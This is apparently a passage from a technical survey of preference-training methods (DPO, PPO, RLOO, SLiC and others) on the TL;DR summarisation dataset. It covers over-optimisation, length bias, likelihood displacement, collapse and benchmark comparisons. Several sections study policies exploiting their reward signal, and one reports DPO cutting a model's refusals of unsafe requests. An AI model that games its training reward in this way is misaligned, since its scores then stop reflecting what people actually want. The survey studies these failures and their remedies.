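Offline DPO does not always trail PPO on TL;DR, so it is hard to say how much of PPO's lead disappears when DPO is trained online. Rafailov and colleagues found offline DPO slightly ahead of PPO. In a comparison by Guo and colleagues, raters gave offline DPO a mean score of 3.46 and reinforcement learning against a reward model 3.38.

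In a four-way comparison by Guo and colleagues, raters chose online DPO's summary 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7% and the reinforcement learning policy's 6%. They chose the summary from a second reinforcement learning policy, whose reward model was trained on PaLM 2's labels, 3% of the time, and the remaining comparisons were ties. Online DPO's summaries were longer, but they also scored higher among summaries of similar length.

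Much of this lead depended on direct access to the large labeller. Guo and colleagues trained another online DPO policy with the same reward model as the second reinforcement learning policy. It beat that policy, but won less than 30% of its comparisons with the online DPO policy trained directly on PaLM 2's labels. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' test with fresh samples, which also used a shared reward model, online DPO lost to PPO, so the two results don't support a single figure for the remaining gap.

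Offline DPO needs no sampling and can run with one network in memory. Online DPO must generate two summaries per post throughout training and keep the policy, the reference model and a judge available. Compared with PPO, it avoids only the value network and its updates. RLOO and GRPO avoid these too, so online DPO has no memory advantage over them, though it may still be faster because it can learn from older samples.

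That advantage may also be shrinking, as researchers try to make reinforcement learning rely less on fresh samples. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO can't update until it has finished every sample in a group. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trace instability in REINFORCE and GRPO to a few old samples that dominate the updates. They lower the learning rate when this happens and report stable training on samples up to 128 steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method using old samples equals or beats GRPO. These experiments cover mathematics, code, reasoning and tool use, where programs can often check an answer, so the results may not carry over to summaries scored by a learned reward model.

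### Labels from language models

Using a language model instead of people to label pairs makes online training possible, but the labelling adds to the computing needed. Guo and colleagues' online DPO policy overtook the offline one after about 4,000 steps of 128 posts each. By then PaLM 2 had labelled 512,000 pairs, about eight times the number of human comparisons in the dataset, and had processed each pair twice to allow for the effect of the order in which the summaries were presented.

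A prompted labeller is easier to redirect than a reward model, which needs new labels and further training. On a dialogue task, Guo and colleagues asked the labeller to favour either short or very short answers. The average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90 with the first instruction and 40 with the second. Quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26 respectively, although the very short answers still scored slightly above the SFT model's 3.19. The same approach could control the length of summaries, which tends to grow in preference training.

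*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a way to train with fewer judgements from a strong labeller. Claude Opus 4.5 stands in for a human expert and writes feedback on research plans by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Another copy of Haiku uses this feedback to score further plans. The paper treats training directly on the expert's scores as an upper limit on performance, but considers it too expensive in practice.

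Written feedback can carry more information than a choice between two summaries. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues trained a policy to generate text that fits a given piece of feedback. On summarisation, the policy matched PPO with 20% of the samples.

### Using the size of a preference

A label that records only which summary is better doesn't show how much better it is. Judges that give scores can also supply the size of the gap. PPO uses the size of the gap through its reward model, but DPO and SLiC-HF discard it, and BRIO keeps only the order of the candidates.

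Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add the score gap to DPO in two ways. Writing s for the better response's score minus the worse one's, and h for the policy's shift towards the better response, the losses for one pair are

$$L_{RDPO} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta h - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,s\Big) \qquad\qquad L_{ML\text{-}RDPO} = -\log \sigma(\beta h) + \frac{(\beta h - s)^2}{2V}$$

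Smaller values of β₁ and V give the scores more influence, which makes sense when the scores are accurate. In RDPO, a pair with a larger score gap keeps contributing to training for longer. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5, before multiplying by β. With β₁ = β, RDPO gives a pair with a gap of 0.2 a weight of 0.55 and a pair with a gap of 3 a weight of 0.95.

ML-RDPO also gives each pair a finite target, which DPO lacks when a pair has only one label. With V = 1, the loss is lowest at βh = 0.56 for a pair with a gap of 0.2, and at βh = 3.05 for a pair with a gap of 3. IPO also has a finite target, but it is the same for both pairs.

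Viano and colleagues prove that accurate score gaps can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. In the standard worst-case guarantee for DPO, that number grows in proportion to R²e⁴ᴿ, where R is the largest possible reward. Doubling R from 1 to 2 therefore multiplies the number by more than 200. Their methods remove the exponential factor if the scores are accurate, and still work if the scores are somewhat noisy.

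In tests with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the best average win rate on two chat benchmarks and ML-RDPO came second, ahead of DPO and IPO. Summaries may benefit less from score gaps. In the original SLiC experiments, the margin loss, which also uses them, did no better than the pairwise loss. The nine-point scale in the TL;DR labels would allow a more direct test, but it records the labellers' confidence, not how much better one summary was.

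## How training goes wrong

A policy can keep improving its training score while readers like its summaries less and less. This is over-optimisation, and it happens with or without a reward model. Preference training can also make summaries longer, lower the probability of the summaries people preferred, or collapse.

### Over-optimisation against a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues trained several PPO policies with different KL penalties against an earlier version of their reward model, and labellers compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but when the penalty was weak enough, labellers liked the summaries less as the reward model's scores rose.

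Small changes in β greatly changed how far the policy moved from the SFT model. The KL divergence was 3.8 with β at 0.10 and 19 with β at 0.05. The policy that moved furthest had a divergence of about 250. Its printed summaries still give the rough gist of each post, but nearly all follow one template: somebody "stubbornly" does something, this ends up "negatively effecting" something else, and the writer finishes by begging for help.

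The reward model's training data partly explain the failure. Only about 2,600 of its 47,000 comparisons included a summary from a PPO policy, and that policy had a KL divergence of 1.8, so the data contained almost nothing like the summaries the model later had to score. The final reward models were trained on thousands more comparisons of summaries from policies with higher KL divergences. With these models, PPO reached divergences of 14 and 18, and its summaries still beat the references. The KL divergence a policy can safely reach therefore depends on the reward model.

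Tracing the whole curve with human labels is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled the data for a second reward model, and they trained policies against the second while tracking the score from the first. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

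where a and b are constants that change smoothly with the size of the reward model. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is back where it started when d is e times as large. In terms of KL divergence, a policy loses everything it has gained by the time it has moved about 7.4 times as far as the peak.

Automatic metrics have the same problem. Stiennon and colleagues tried best-of-N with up to 2,048 summaries per post. When they scored the summaries with ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models. Most evaluations of BRIO use ROUGE or similar metrics, so they could miss such a decline.

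The usual remedies are a stronger KL penalty, new labels on the current policy's summaries, and stopping training early based on human judgements. Researchers have also trained several reward models and penalised summaries on which the models' scores disagree.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 TL;DR comparisons, using DPO, IPO and the version of SLiC with a reference model. They tried seven values of β for each loss and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries of 256 posts with the reference summaries.

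For all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL divergence and then fell. Policies with a low β, which allows more drift, mostly did best within the first quarter of a single pass over the data (about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates). The learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 updates. After the peak, the win rate fell while the KL divergence kept growing. Each win rate was measured on 256 posts and has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so any one curve could be misleading, but the pattern recurred across losses and model sizes. GPT-4's preference for longer text probably doesn't explain the decline, since policies with a lower β tend to write longer summaries.

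DPO and SLiC behaved similarly, but IPO over-optimised less and generally stayed closer to the reference model at the same β. This may be because IPO pulls the policy back once the policy's shift towards the preferred summary (h) passes the target.

Model size also mattered. The 1-billion-parameter policies drifted furthest and began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with IPO showed little or no decline. A small model therefore needs closer monitoring, even though it costs less to train.

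Gao and colleagues' formula also fits these results when the win rate replaces the gold score. Its error is half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fits about as well as the formula, so the data support the general shape more than its exact form.

Training statistics are a poor guide to when a model is getting worse. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had much relation to the win rate. IPO's accuracy was weakly related to the win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. Someone choosing a checkpoint by its loss could therefore pick one saved well after quality had peaked. The remedy is to sample summaries during training and have people, or a judge not used in training, compare them.

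### Longer summaries

In the TL;DR comparisons, the preferred summaries average 37.9 tokens and the others 35.2, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. A policy trained on them can exaggerate this difference enormously. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO and found that its outputs were about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of β gave longer summaries. (SLiC-HF's direct variant had the same tendency.)

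Their remedy is to subtract a cost η for every token from the reward. Repeating DPO's derivation with r(x,y) − η|y| in place of r(x,y) gives

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta h + \eta\,(|y^+| - |y^-|)\big)$$

The extra term is positive when the preferred summary is the longer one, which reduces the pair's influence on training, and negative when it is the shorter one, which increases it. In the worked example, people preferred summary A, with 30 tokens, to summary C, with 18, and h was 2. At β = 0.1, DPO gave this pair a weight of 0.045. Adding the term with η = 0.05 lowers the weight to 0.031. If people had preferred C, the term would have raised the weight from 0.055 to 0.069.

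The same derivation shows how strong the correction is. Each extra token multiplies the probability a summary would have under the best policy without the correction by exp(−η/β), before rescaling. With these settings the factor is about 0.61, so ten extra tokens make a summary roughly 150 times less probable. The effect depends on the ratio of η to β, so a value of η that suits one β may be far too strong or too weak for another.

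On TL;DR, the correction shortened summaries considerably. Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare them with the preferred summaries in the dataset, and the win rate at a given β fell slightly, by less than the margin of error. The correction did better when policies were compared at similar summary lengths. Corrected policies with a low β wrote summaries about as long as those of an uncorrected policy with β = 0.5, and their win rate was close to 15% higher.

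That comparison doesn't hold the KL divergence fixed. The corrected policies had moved much further from the reference model, while the uncorrected policy's outputs had stayed short because it remained close to that model. The correction seems to help by letting the policy change in other ways without lengthening its outputs.

It is less clear why DPO exaggerates length. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between length and the implicit reward on the preference pairs, but length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in the implicit reward on text the trained policies had written. They conclude that the bias appears mainly outside the training data, much as a reward model can be inaccurate on unfamiliar summaries.

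This correlation between length and implicit reward may arise partly because the reward is summed over tokens. On the policy's own samples, each token adds a non-negative amount on average, so longer samples tend to score higher even if the policy has no preference for length. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of a learned bias than it first appears, although outputs do get longer.

Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar regression on models of different sizes. Length explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model and in policies that stayed closer to the reference model. The researchers suggest that a model with little room to change relies on simple features such as length.

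They also tested whether controlling length prevents over-optimisation, but the 2.8-billion-parameter policy still got worse after a certain point, and the correction may even have made the decline steeper. At low KL divergence, the corrected policy also had a lower win rate than the ordinary one. Even when length is controlled, a policy can exploit its training signal in other ways.

Other remedies change how the loss measures a summary's probability. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) rewrites the likelihood in DPO's loss to reduce its sensitivity to length, and reports better results with outputs 10 to 40% shorter. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, which is BRIO's score with α = 1:

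$$L_{SimPO} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\frac{\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|} - \frac{\log \pi(y^- \mid x)}{|y^-|}\Big] - m\Big)$$

Here m is a fixed margin.

### When preferred summaries become less probable

DPO's loss depends only on h, so it can fall while the preferred summary becomes less probable. Suppose one policy raises the log-probability of the preferred summary, A, by 3 and lowers that of the rejected summary, C, by 3. Another lowers A's by 4 and C's by 10. Both policies have h = 6 and, at β = 0.1, a loss of 0.437, but the first makes A 20 times more probable and the second makes it 55 times less probable. SLiC's ranking term is also the same for both, since each leaves A's total log-probability 2 above C's.

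Huang and colleagues saw this kind of fall on TL;DR, where DPO's implicit reward tended to drop for both preferred and rejected summaries. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The fall is harmless if the lost probability goes to summaries as good as the preferred one, but they call it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse ones.

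They showed that this can happen in a very simple setting. Each model had to say whether it agreed with a statement, in a single token. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred answers and then trained it with DPO on just one statement. The table shows averages over ten statements:

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred token, start and lowest | Opposing or weaker answers that gained |
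|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85, 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma, 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65, 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3, 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98, 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama 3, 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99, 0.03 | None listed |

In the last row, the fall was harmless because the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". The harmful cases involved two answers with similar meanings.

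This happens because a model scores each token by multiplying a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, by a fixed-length vector for that token. In a simplified example, each vector is a single number, and the tokens have these values: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". Training the hidden vector to favour "No" over "Never" moves it in the direction of their difference, which is −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5. A step of that size changes the score of "Never" by −0.75, that of "No" by −0.5 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained the most.

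A summariser could in principle make the same mistake. For example, training it to prefer "The council criticised the bridge" to "The council rejected the bridge" might make it more likely to write "approved".

For longer texts, Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of a pair with what they call the CHES score. Let S⁺ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred text, and S⁻ the same sum for the other text:

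$$\text{CHES} = S^+ \cdot S^- - \|S^+\|^2$$

Unrelated texts tend to have a strongly negative score. The higher the score, the more the preferred text's probability tends to fall. On two general instruction datasets, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to the fall, but other similarity measures did not.

When Razin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this. Adding a supervised term to the loss, as BRIO and SLiC-HF do, also helps keep the preferred text probable, but was less effective than filtering.

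None of these tests used a summarisation dataset. Two summaries of the same post usually share a lot of content, so displacement is likely on TL;DR. The harm may be smaller, though, if the probability moves to other reasonable summaries.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that some decline is normal. If the reference model has learned to imitate the preferred summaries, those summaries resemble samples from the reference model. The average change in their log-probability is then approximately

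$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = -D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

This is zero at the start of training and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. On TL;DR, win rates rose at first as the preferred summaries became less probable, and fell only after that probability had dropped further, so a moderate drop was part of the improvement.

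The approximation is rough for TL;DR, because the preferred summaries came from many models and from Reddit posters. It also can't be the full explanation, because Razin and colleagues saw the same fall in probability in models that had not been fine-tuned on the preferred answers. The two findings are compatible, since a fall in the probability of the preferred summaries doesn't by itself show whether the summaries that replace them are better or worse.

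### Probability outside the data

DPO's loss doesn't determine how much probability the model gives to summaries that aren't in any preference pair. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, infinitely many policies reach the lowest loss while giving probability to such summaries. They consider this the main reason DPO over-optimises even though it doesn't use a reward model to score unfamiliar summaries.

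In one experiment, a small network chose a path through a tree, taking one of three branches at each step. It first learned to imitate three paths and then trained on a single preference between two of them. With DPO, IPO and SLiC alike, a substantial share of the probability moved to a few paths absent from the data, at every β tested. DPO's results varied a lot between runs, and in some cases the preferred path kept much of its probability. A single preference pair is a deliberately extreme case, so the experiment shows that the losses allow this behaviour, but not how often it spoils a summariser trained on 92,000 pairs.

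Rafailov and colleagues also suggest why a low β makes the problem worse. A DPO policy's token probabilities imply an estimate of future reward. At each step, this estimate depends on every possible next token, including tokens that never appear at that point in the data. As β approaches zero, the estimate approaches the value of the highest-rated token, so one overrated token is enough to distort it. This would explain how a policy can rank the training pairs correctly and still write poor summaries.

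A policy can benefit from moving outside its training data, because the best summary of a post is probably not in the dataset. PPO's policies also write summaries that no labeller has seen, but the reward model and the KL penalty both act on them. The penalty is the more dependable safeguard, because the reward model can be inaccurate on unfamiliar text. This is a reason to add such a penalty to DPO, as Song and colleagues did.

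### Collapse and sensitive settings

PPO's value network is another source of failure. Its errors can make a good summary less probable, and they may damage the policy early in training if the value network and policy share parameters. Low numerical precision can also make PPO collapse, as one of the benchmarks in the next section shows.

Removing the value network doesn't guarantee stable training. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia policies on TL;DR with RLOO, which has no value network. They wanted to know whether online training could do without a reference model, since SimPO manages without one offline. In place of the KL penalty, they gave the policy a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability:

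$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

They divided by length because a policy could otherwise increase its bonus just by writing more. GPT-4o-mini compared the summaries with the references.

| Model size | Learning rate of 10⁻⁶ | Lower learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | Over-optimised | Stable at 10⁻⁷, better than SFT |
| 2.8B | Over-optimised | Over-optimised at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸, no better than SFT |
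| 6.9B | Over-optimised | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |

With the ordinary KL penalty, training was stable and effective at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The 1-billion-parameter policy did about as well at 10⁻⁷ without the entropy bonus as with it, so the stable runs were probably due to the low learning rate rather than the bonus.

The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference model, but the entropy bonus does not. Suppose the policy writes 30 tokens of garbled text with a log-probability of −30, and the reference model assigns that text −90. With β = 0.05, the KL penalty deducts 3 points, and it grows as the policy drifts further. The entropy bonus ignores the reference model, so the garbled text gets the same bonus as a fluent summary with the same average log-probability.

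Çağatan and Akgün tested whether the size of the updates caused the problem. They restricted the clipping range of the 2.8-billion-parameter policy to as little as 0.0001, compared with the 0.2 common in PPO, but the policy still drifted faster and faster until it over-optimised. They also reversed the sign of the bonus to reward the policy for concentrating its probability. This worked for the smallest model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but no setting they tried worked for the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

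Each setting was run with only one random seed, so the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable may be due to chance. The difference between the bonus and the KL penalty is more convincing, because it was large and the bonus failed at all six strengths tested on that model.

These results don't mean that BRIO or the original SLiC-HF needs a reference model. Like SimPO, both train offline on a fixed set of summaries and use a margin. Çağatan and Akgün measured the reference model's log-ratio between preferred and rejected summaries during DPO training and found that its average stayed within a narrow range. They suggest that in offline training, the reference model may act mostly like a margin that varies from pair to pair. They consider a reference model neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent over-optimisation, which also depends on the learning rate, the margin and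 the size of the model.

Offline training can be fragile too. Çağatan and Akgün planned to repeat their experiments on a dialogue dataset but couldn't reproduce the published DPO results with either the original code or the TRL library. DPO failed to beat the SFT model, and its results varied widely from run to run.

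## Benchmarks of several methods on TL;DR

A fair comparison should start every method from the same model and tune each one equally, because small changes in settings can decide whether a method works at all. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) came close to this on TL;DR, comparing 18 methods, including PPO, DPO and SLiC but not BRIO.

### Eighteen methods from one starting model

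Every policy started from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned for summarisation. A Gemma reward model of the same size supplied the training signal. For each method, Spangher and colleagues tried all 27 combinations of three learning rates, three KL penalty weights and three values of one setting specific to that method. They repeated the sweep on a dialogue dataset, and on TL;DR with a rule-based reward that combined ROUGE with a length penalty. The benchmark took over 3,500 training runs.

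They picked the best runs by reward and ROUGE, then compared each method's output with the SFT model's on 200 prompts. They report results from two judges, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller one is apparently the reward model used in training. The table gives win rates against the SFT model for policies trained on the reward model, so 50% means no improvement:

| Method | TL;DR, 2B judge | TL;DR, 7B judge | Dialogue, 7B judge |
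|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65% | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 66% | 69% | 51% |
| DPO | 62% | 69% | 69% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 64% | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| RSO | 58% | 61% | 66% |
| PPO | 54% | 58% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 48% | 52% |

(Best-of-N cloning trains the policy to imitate the best of several samples.)

With 200 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 7 points either way at 95% confidence. PPO's 54% with the smaller judge is therefore compatible with no improvement at all. The margin for a gap between two methods is wider, at 9 to 10 points, because both win rates are uncertain:

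| Comparison on TL;DR | Gap, 2B judge | Gap, 7B judge | Larger than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO over PPO | 8 | 11 | Only with the 7B judge |
| GRPO over PPO | 11 | 17 | With both |
| GRPO over DPO | 3 | 6 | With neither |
| DPO over SLiC | 14 | 21 | With both |
| PPO over SLiC | 6 | 10 | Only just, with the 7B judge |

This evidence is too weak to rank the top five methods. IPO, REINFORCE with baseline and best-of-N cloning each beat PPO by 10 to 12 points with both judges, which is slightly more than the margin. But 18 methods make 153 pairs, and if all the methods were equally good, about 8 pairs would still differ by more than the margin. The margin also accounts only for the choice of prompts, and a second training run with the same settings could give a different policy.

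Spangher and colleagues chose 200 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. That is enough to test whether a method beats the SFT model, since a true win rate of about 60% would usually be detected. When comparing two methods, their win rates would have to differ by about 14 points to give the same chance of detecting the difference.

The judge adds further uncertainty because the researchers put its accuracy at only 70%. If its mistakes were random, a method that wrote the better summary in a share p of cases would have an expected win rate of 0.3 + 0.4p, which can't exceed 70%. PPO's 58% win rate would then correspond to a true share of 70%, and DPO's 69% to about 98%. DPO is unlikely to have improved nearly every summary, so the judge's mistakes are probably not random. The judge may share some of the reward model's biases, or its accuracy may have been measured on pairs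 that were harder to tell apart. In either case, the 70% figure can't be used to correct the win rates.

### What equal sweeps leave unequal

Testing the same number of settings for each method does not tune them all equally well. For SLiC, the method-specific setting was the weight of the cross-entropy term, tested at 0.5, 1 and 2, and the sweep did not include the margin δ. The original SLiC-HF loss also has no KL penalty, so varying its weight may have had no effect on SLiC.

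SLiC's win rates stayed between 48% and 52% on both datasets, roughly what a policy that had barely changed from the SFT model would get. SLiC-HF beat imitation of the best sample by 21 points when Zhao, Joshi and colleagues introduced it, but here SLiC loses to that baseline by 20 points. A reversal this large is probably due more to how each group trained SLiC than to the loss.

For PPO, the researchers varied the sampling temperature during training (1, 1.5 or 2) but not the clipping range, the weight κ in the advantage estimate or the value network's settings. PPO's best TL;DR run used a temperature of 2, the highest they tried. For most other methods, including DPO, IPO and GRPO, the best learning rate was 10⁻⁷, the lowest in the stated range. Because both values are at the edge of their ranges, better ones may lie outside them. The list of best settings also includes learning rates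 of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which are not in the description of the sweep.

Spangher and colleagues suggest that PPO constrains the policy too much by limiting the size of each update and the distance from the SFT model. This is plausible, but they did not test PPO without clipping or with a better-tuned value network. Earlier PPO policies clearly improved on their SFT models on TL;DR, both in Stiennon and colleagues' human evaluation and in Huang and colleagues' open reproduction. A PPO policy that barely beats its SFT model is therefore probably a weak example of the method.

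This benchmark used an online version of DPO, whereas the original is offline. Its best setting on TL;DR is listed as β = 0. In Rafailov and colleagues' loss, that would make every pair's loss 0.69 regardless of the policy, so the model would learn nothing. β must therefore mean something else in this implementation, perhaps an extra penalty on top of the KL term. The results show that some form of online DPO did well, but they don't directly apply to the offline version.

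Some runs failed completely. One printed summary repeats the fragment "increa" throughout, and another is only the letter "A". The researchers warn that such collapse sometimes earned artificially high rewards, so they recommend checking win rates too. Even the examples they present as good are clipped and have missing spaces between sentences.

They also describe the dataset unusually, with each TL;DR pair made up of a highly rated summary by a Reddit user as the winner and a badly rated one as the loser. OpenAI says that paid labellers chose the winners and that models wrote most of the summaries. The mistake may not have affected training, since the sizes they give (116,000 posts and 96,000 pairs) are close to those of the usual dataset, but it matters to readers who want to know what the reward model was trained on.

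### The comparison that prompted the benchmark

In a 2024 experiment, Spangher and colleagues checked the claim by Ahmadian and colleagues that simple policy gradient methods outperform PPO. Pythia policies with 6.9 billion parameters summarised 1,000 test posts, always choosing the most probable next token. GPT-4 then compared these summaries with the reference summaries.

| Method | Win rate on TL;DR |
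|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples per post | 77.9% |
| RLOO, 2 samples per post | 74.2% |
| RAFT, 4 samples per post | 73.2% |
| RAFT, 2 samples per post | 72.1% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7% |
| Policy gradient with a value network, no clipping | 70.4% |
| PPO | 67.6% |
| DPO | 66.6% |

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) trains the policy to imitate the best of its current samples, much like best-of-N cloning. With 1,000 posts, the margin of error for a gap between two methods is about 4 points. RLOO leads PPO by well over that margin with either two or four samples. REINFORCE with baseline leads PPO by 3 points, which is within the margin, and PPO and DPO are level.

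The comparison favours some methods over others. RLOO and RAFT generated several summaries of each post for every update, so they trained on more text per step than PPO did. DPO trained offline on 93,000 human comparisons, while the others trained against a reward model. The researchers also chose the checkpoint with the highest reward on the test posts and measured the win rate on the same posts, which may have raised the scores slightly.

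REINFORCE with baseline did better than PPO in both experiments, although only the later gap exceeds the margin of error. A policy that imitated its best samples also did better than PPO in both. DPO was level with PPO in 2024 but 11 points ahead in 2025 according to the larger judge.

### A doubly robust alternative to PPO and DPO

Two other papers from 2025 trained DPO on TL;DR as a baseline for a new method. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces DRPO. PPO depends on an accurate reward model and DPO on an accurate reference model, but DRPO needs only one of the two to be accurate.

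It estimates how often the policy's summaries would beat the reference model's. For a human comparison between summaries y₁ and y₂, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[g(y,y_a)\big] \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\big(z-g(y_1,y_2)\big)\left[\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right]$$

Here g is a preference model's estimate of the probability that the first summary beats the second, and z is 1 if the labeller chose y₁ and 0 otherwise. The first part relies only on the preference model, and the second corrects it with the human label. Suppose the model gave y₁ a 70% chance of winning, the labeller chose y₁, and the policy has doubled the probability of y₁ and halved that of y₂. The correction is then ½ × 0.3 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.225. These corrections average zero if the preference model is accurate. If it is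 inaccurate, they remove its error on average, provided the reference model matches the source of the summaries.

TL;DR is a natural test of how methods handle a mismatched reference model, because its comparisons include summaries from many models and no single reference model matches them all. Xu, Ye and colleagues trained Pythia policies with 1 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini choose between the summaries of different methods. They found that both versions of DRPO they tried beat PPO and DPO, and they believe the mismatched reference model contributed to DPO's weaker results.

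The baselines did not get the same treatment. For PPO, the researchers tried three strengths of the KL penalty and kept the weakest, β = 0.05. PPO collapsed in low precision because the value network could not fit the rewards accurately, so they trained it with 32-bit numbers and the other methods in a 16-bit format. The 32-bit numbers take up twice the memory, which is a practical drawback of PPO. The collapse also means a PPO baseline run in low precision may fail for reasons unrelated to its objective.

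For DPO and most of its variants, they used the default settings of the TRL library. The results for these variants show how risky that can be:

| Method compared with DRPO on TL;DR | DRPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| ORPO | 57.5% |
| cDPO | 63.5% |
| rDPO | 65.0% |
| RSO | 69.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% |
| CPO | 90.0% |
| IPO | 98.5% |

(The unfamiliar names are further variants of preference training without a separate reward model.)

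DRPO beat IPO in 98.5% of comparisons here, yet IPO was among the best methods in the benchmark by Spangher and colleagues, who had tuned it. This suggests that the IPO run here failed, perhaps because its default β was wrong for this task. DRPO may well be better than a good IPO policy, but we can't tell from this comparison by how much.

The printed summaries show the kind of text the judge was comparing. One PPO summary copies whole sentences from a post about smoking and leaves out the poster's main worry, that she has been lying to her boyfriend about it. A DPO summary describes a search as lasting four years, when it took a few weeks and happened four years earlier. The researchers selected these examples to illustrate DRPO's advantage, so the examples don't show how common such errors were.

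### A different loss for the same target

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, keep DPO's target policy but change the loss that leads to it. They call the method Bregman preference optimisation. (Its abbreviation is BPO, but it has nothing to do with the BPO that updates its reference model during training.) They write the loss in terms of

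$$R = e^{-\beta h}$$

which is the odds, according to the implicit reward, that the rejected summary is better than the preferred one. DPO's loss is log(1 + R). The researchers show that a whole family of losses in R has the same best policy as DPO, provided that the model is flexible enough. Their preferred member of the family is

$$L = \frac{R^{\,a+1}}{4(a+1)} - \frac{R^{-a}}{4a}$$

where a controls how much weight the loss gives to pairs the policy has already learned.

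The comparison on TL;DR follows the set-up of the original DPO experiments, with a public SFT version of GPT-J, β = 0.5 for every method and one pass over 93,000 human comparisons. The other two baselines are f-DPO, which replaces the KL penalty with a different measure of distance, and f-PO, which changes how training measures the distance to DPO's target policy. GPT-4 judged summaries sampled at temperature 0.25:

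| Method | Win rate against preferred summaries | Win rate against SFT | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.0% | 63.0% | 0.276 |
| f-DPO | 46.0% | 60.5% | 0.258 |
| f-PO | 52.5% | 70.5% | 0.302 |
| Bregman preference optimisation | 61.0% | 71.0% | 0.318 |

Higher entropy means more varied summaries. Preference training often makes summaries better but more alike, whereas the new loss did best on all three measures.

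The test used only 100 posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of summaries twice, once in each order, but two verdicts on the same pair carry less information than verdicts on two different posts. Treating the data as 100 comparisons gives a margin of error of about 14 points for the gap between two methods. The 14-point lead over DPO when both methods are compared with the preferred summaries is right at that margin, and the 8-point lead when both are compared with the SFT model is well within it.

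There is also a simpler way to describe the winning loss. On TL;DR, Kim and colleagues set a = −0.5. The two terms of the formula are then equal and add up to √R, or

$$L = e^{-\beta h/2}$$

This is the exponential curve from Tang and colleagues' family of losses, with β halved. At the start of training, it gives each pair the same weight as DPO does, 0.5 before multiplying by β. When βh reaches 2, the weight has fallen to 0.12 under DPO and 0.18 under the new loss, so pairs the policy has learned keep contributing for longer. Kim and colleagues also stopped R from falling below 0.025, so a pair stops contributing once h reaches about 7.4.

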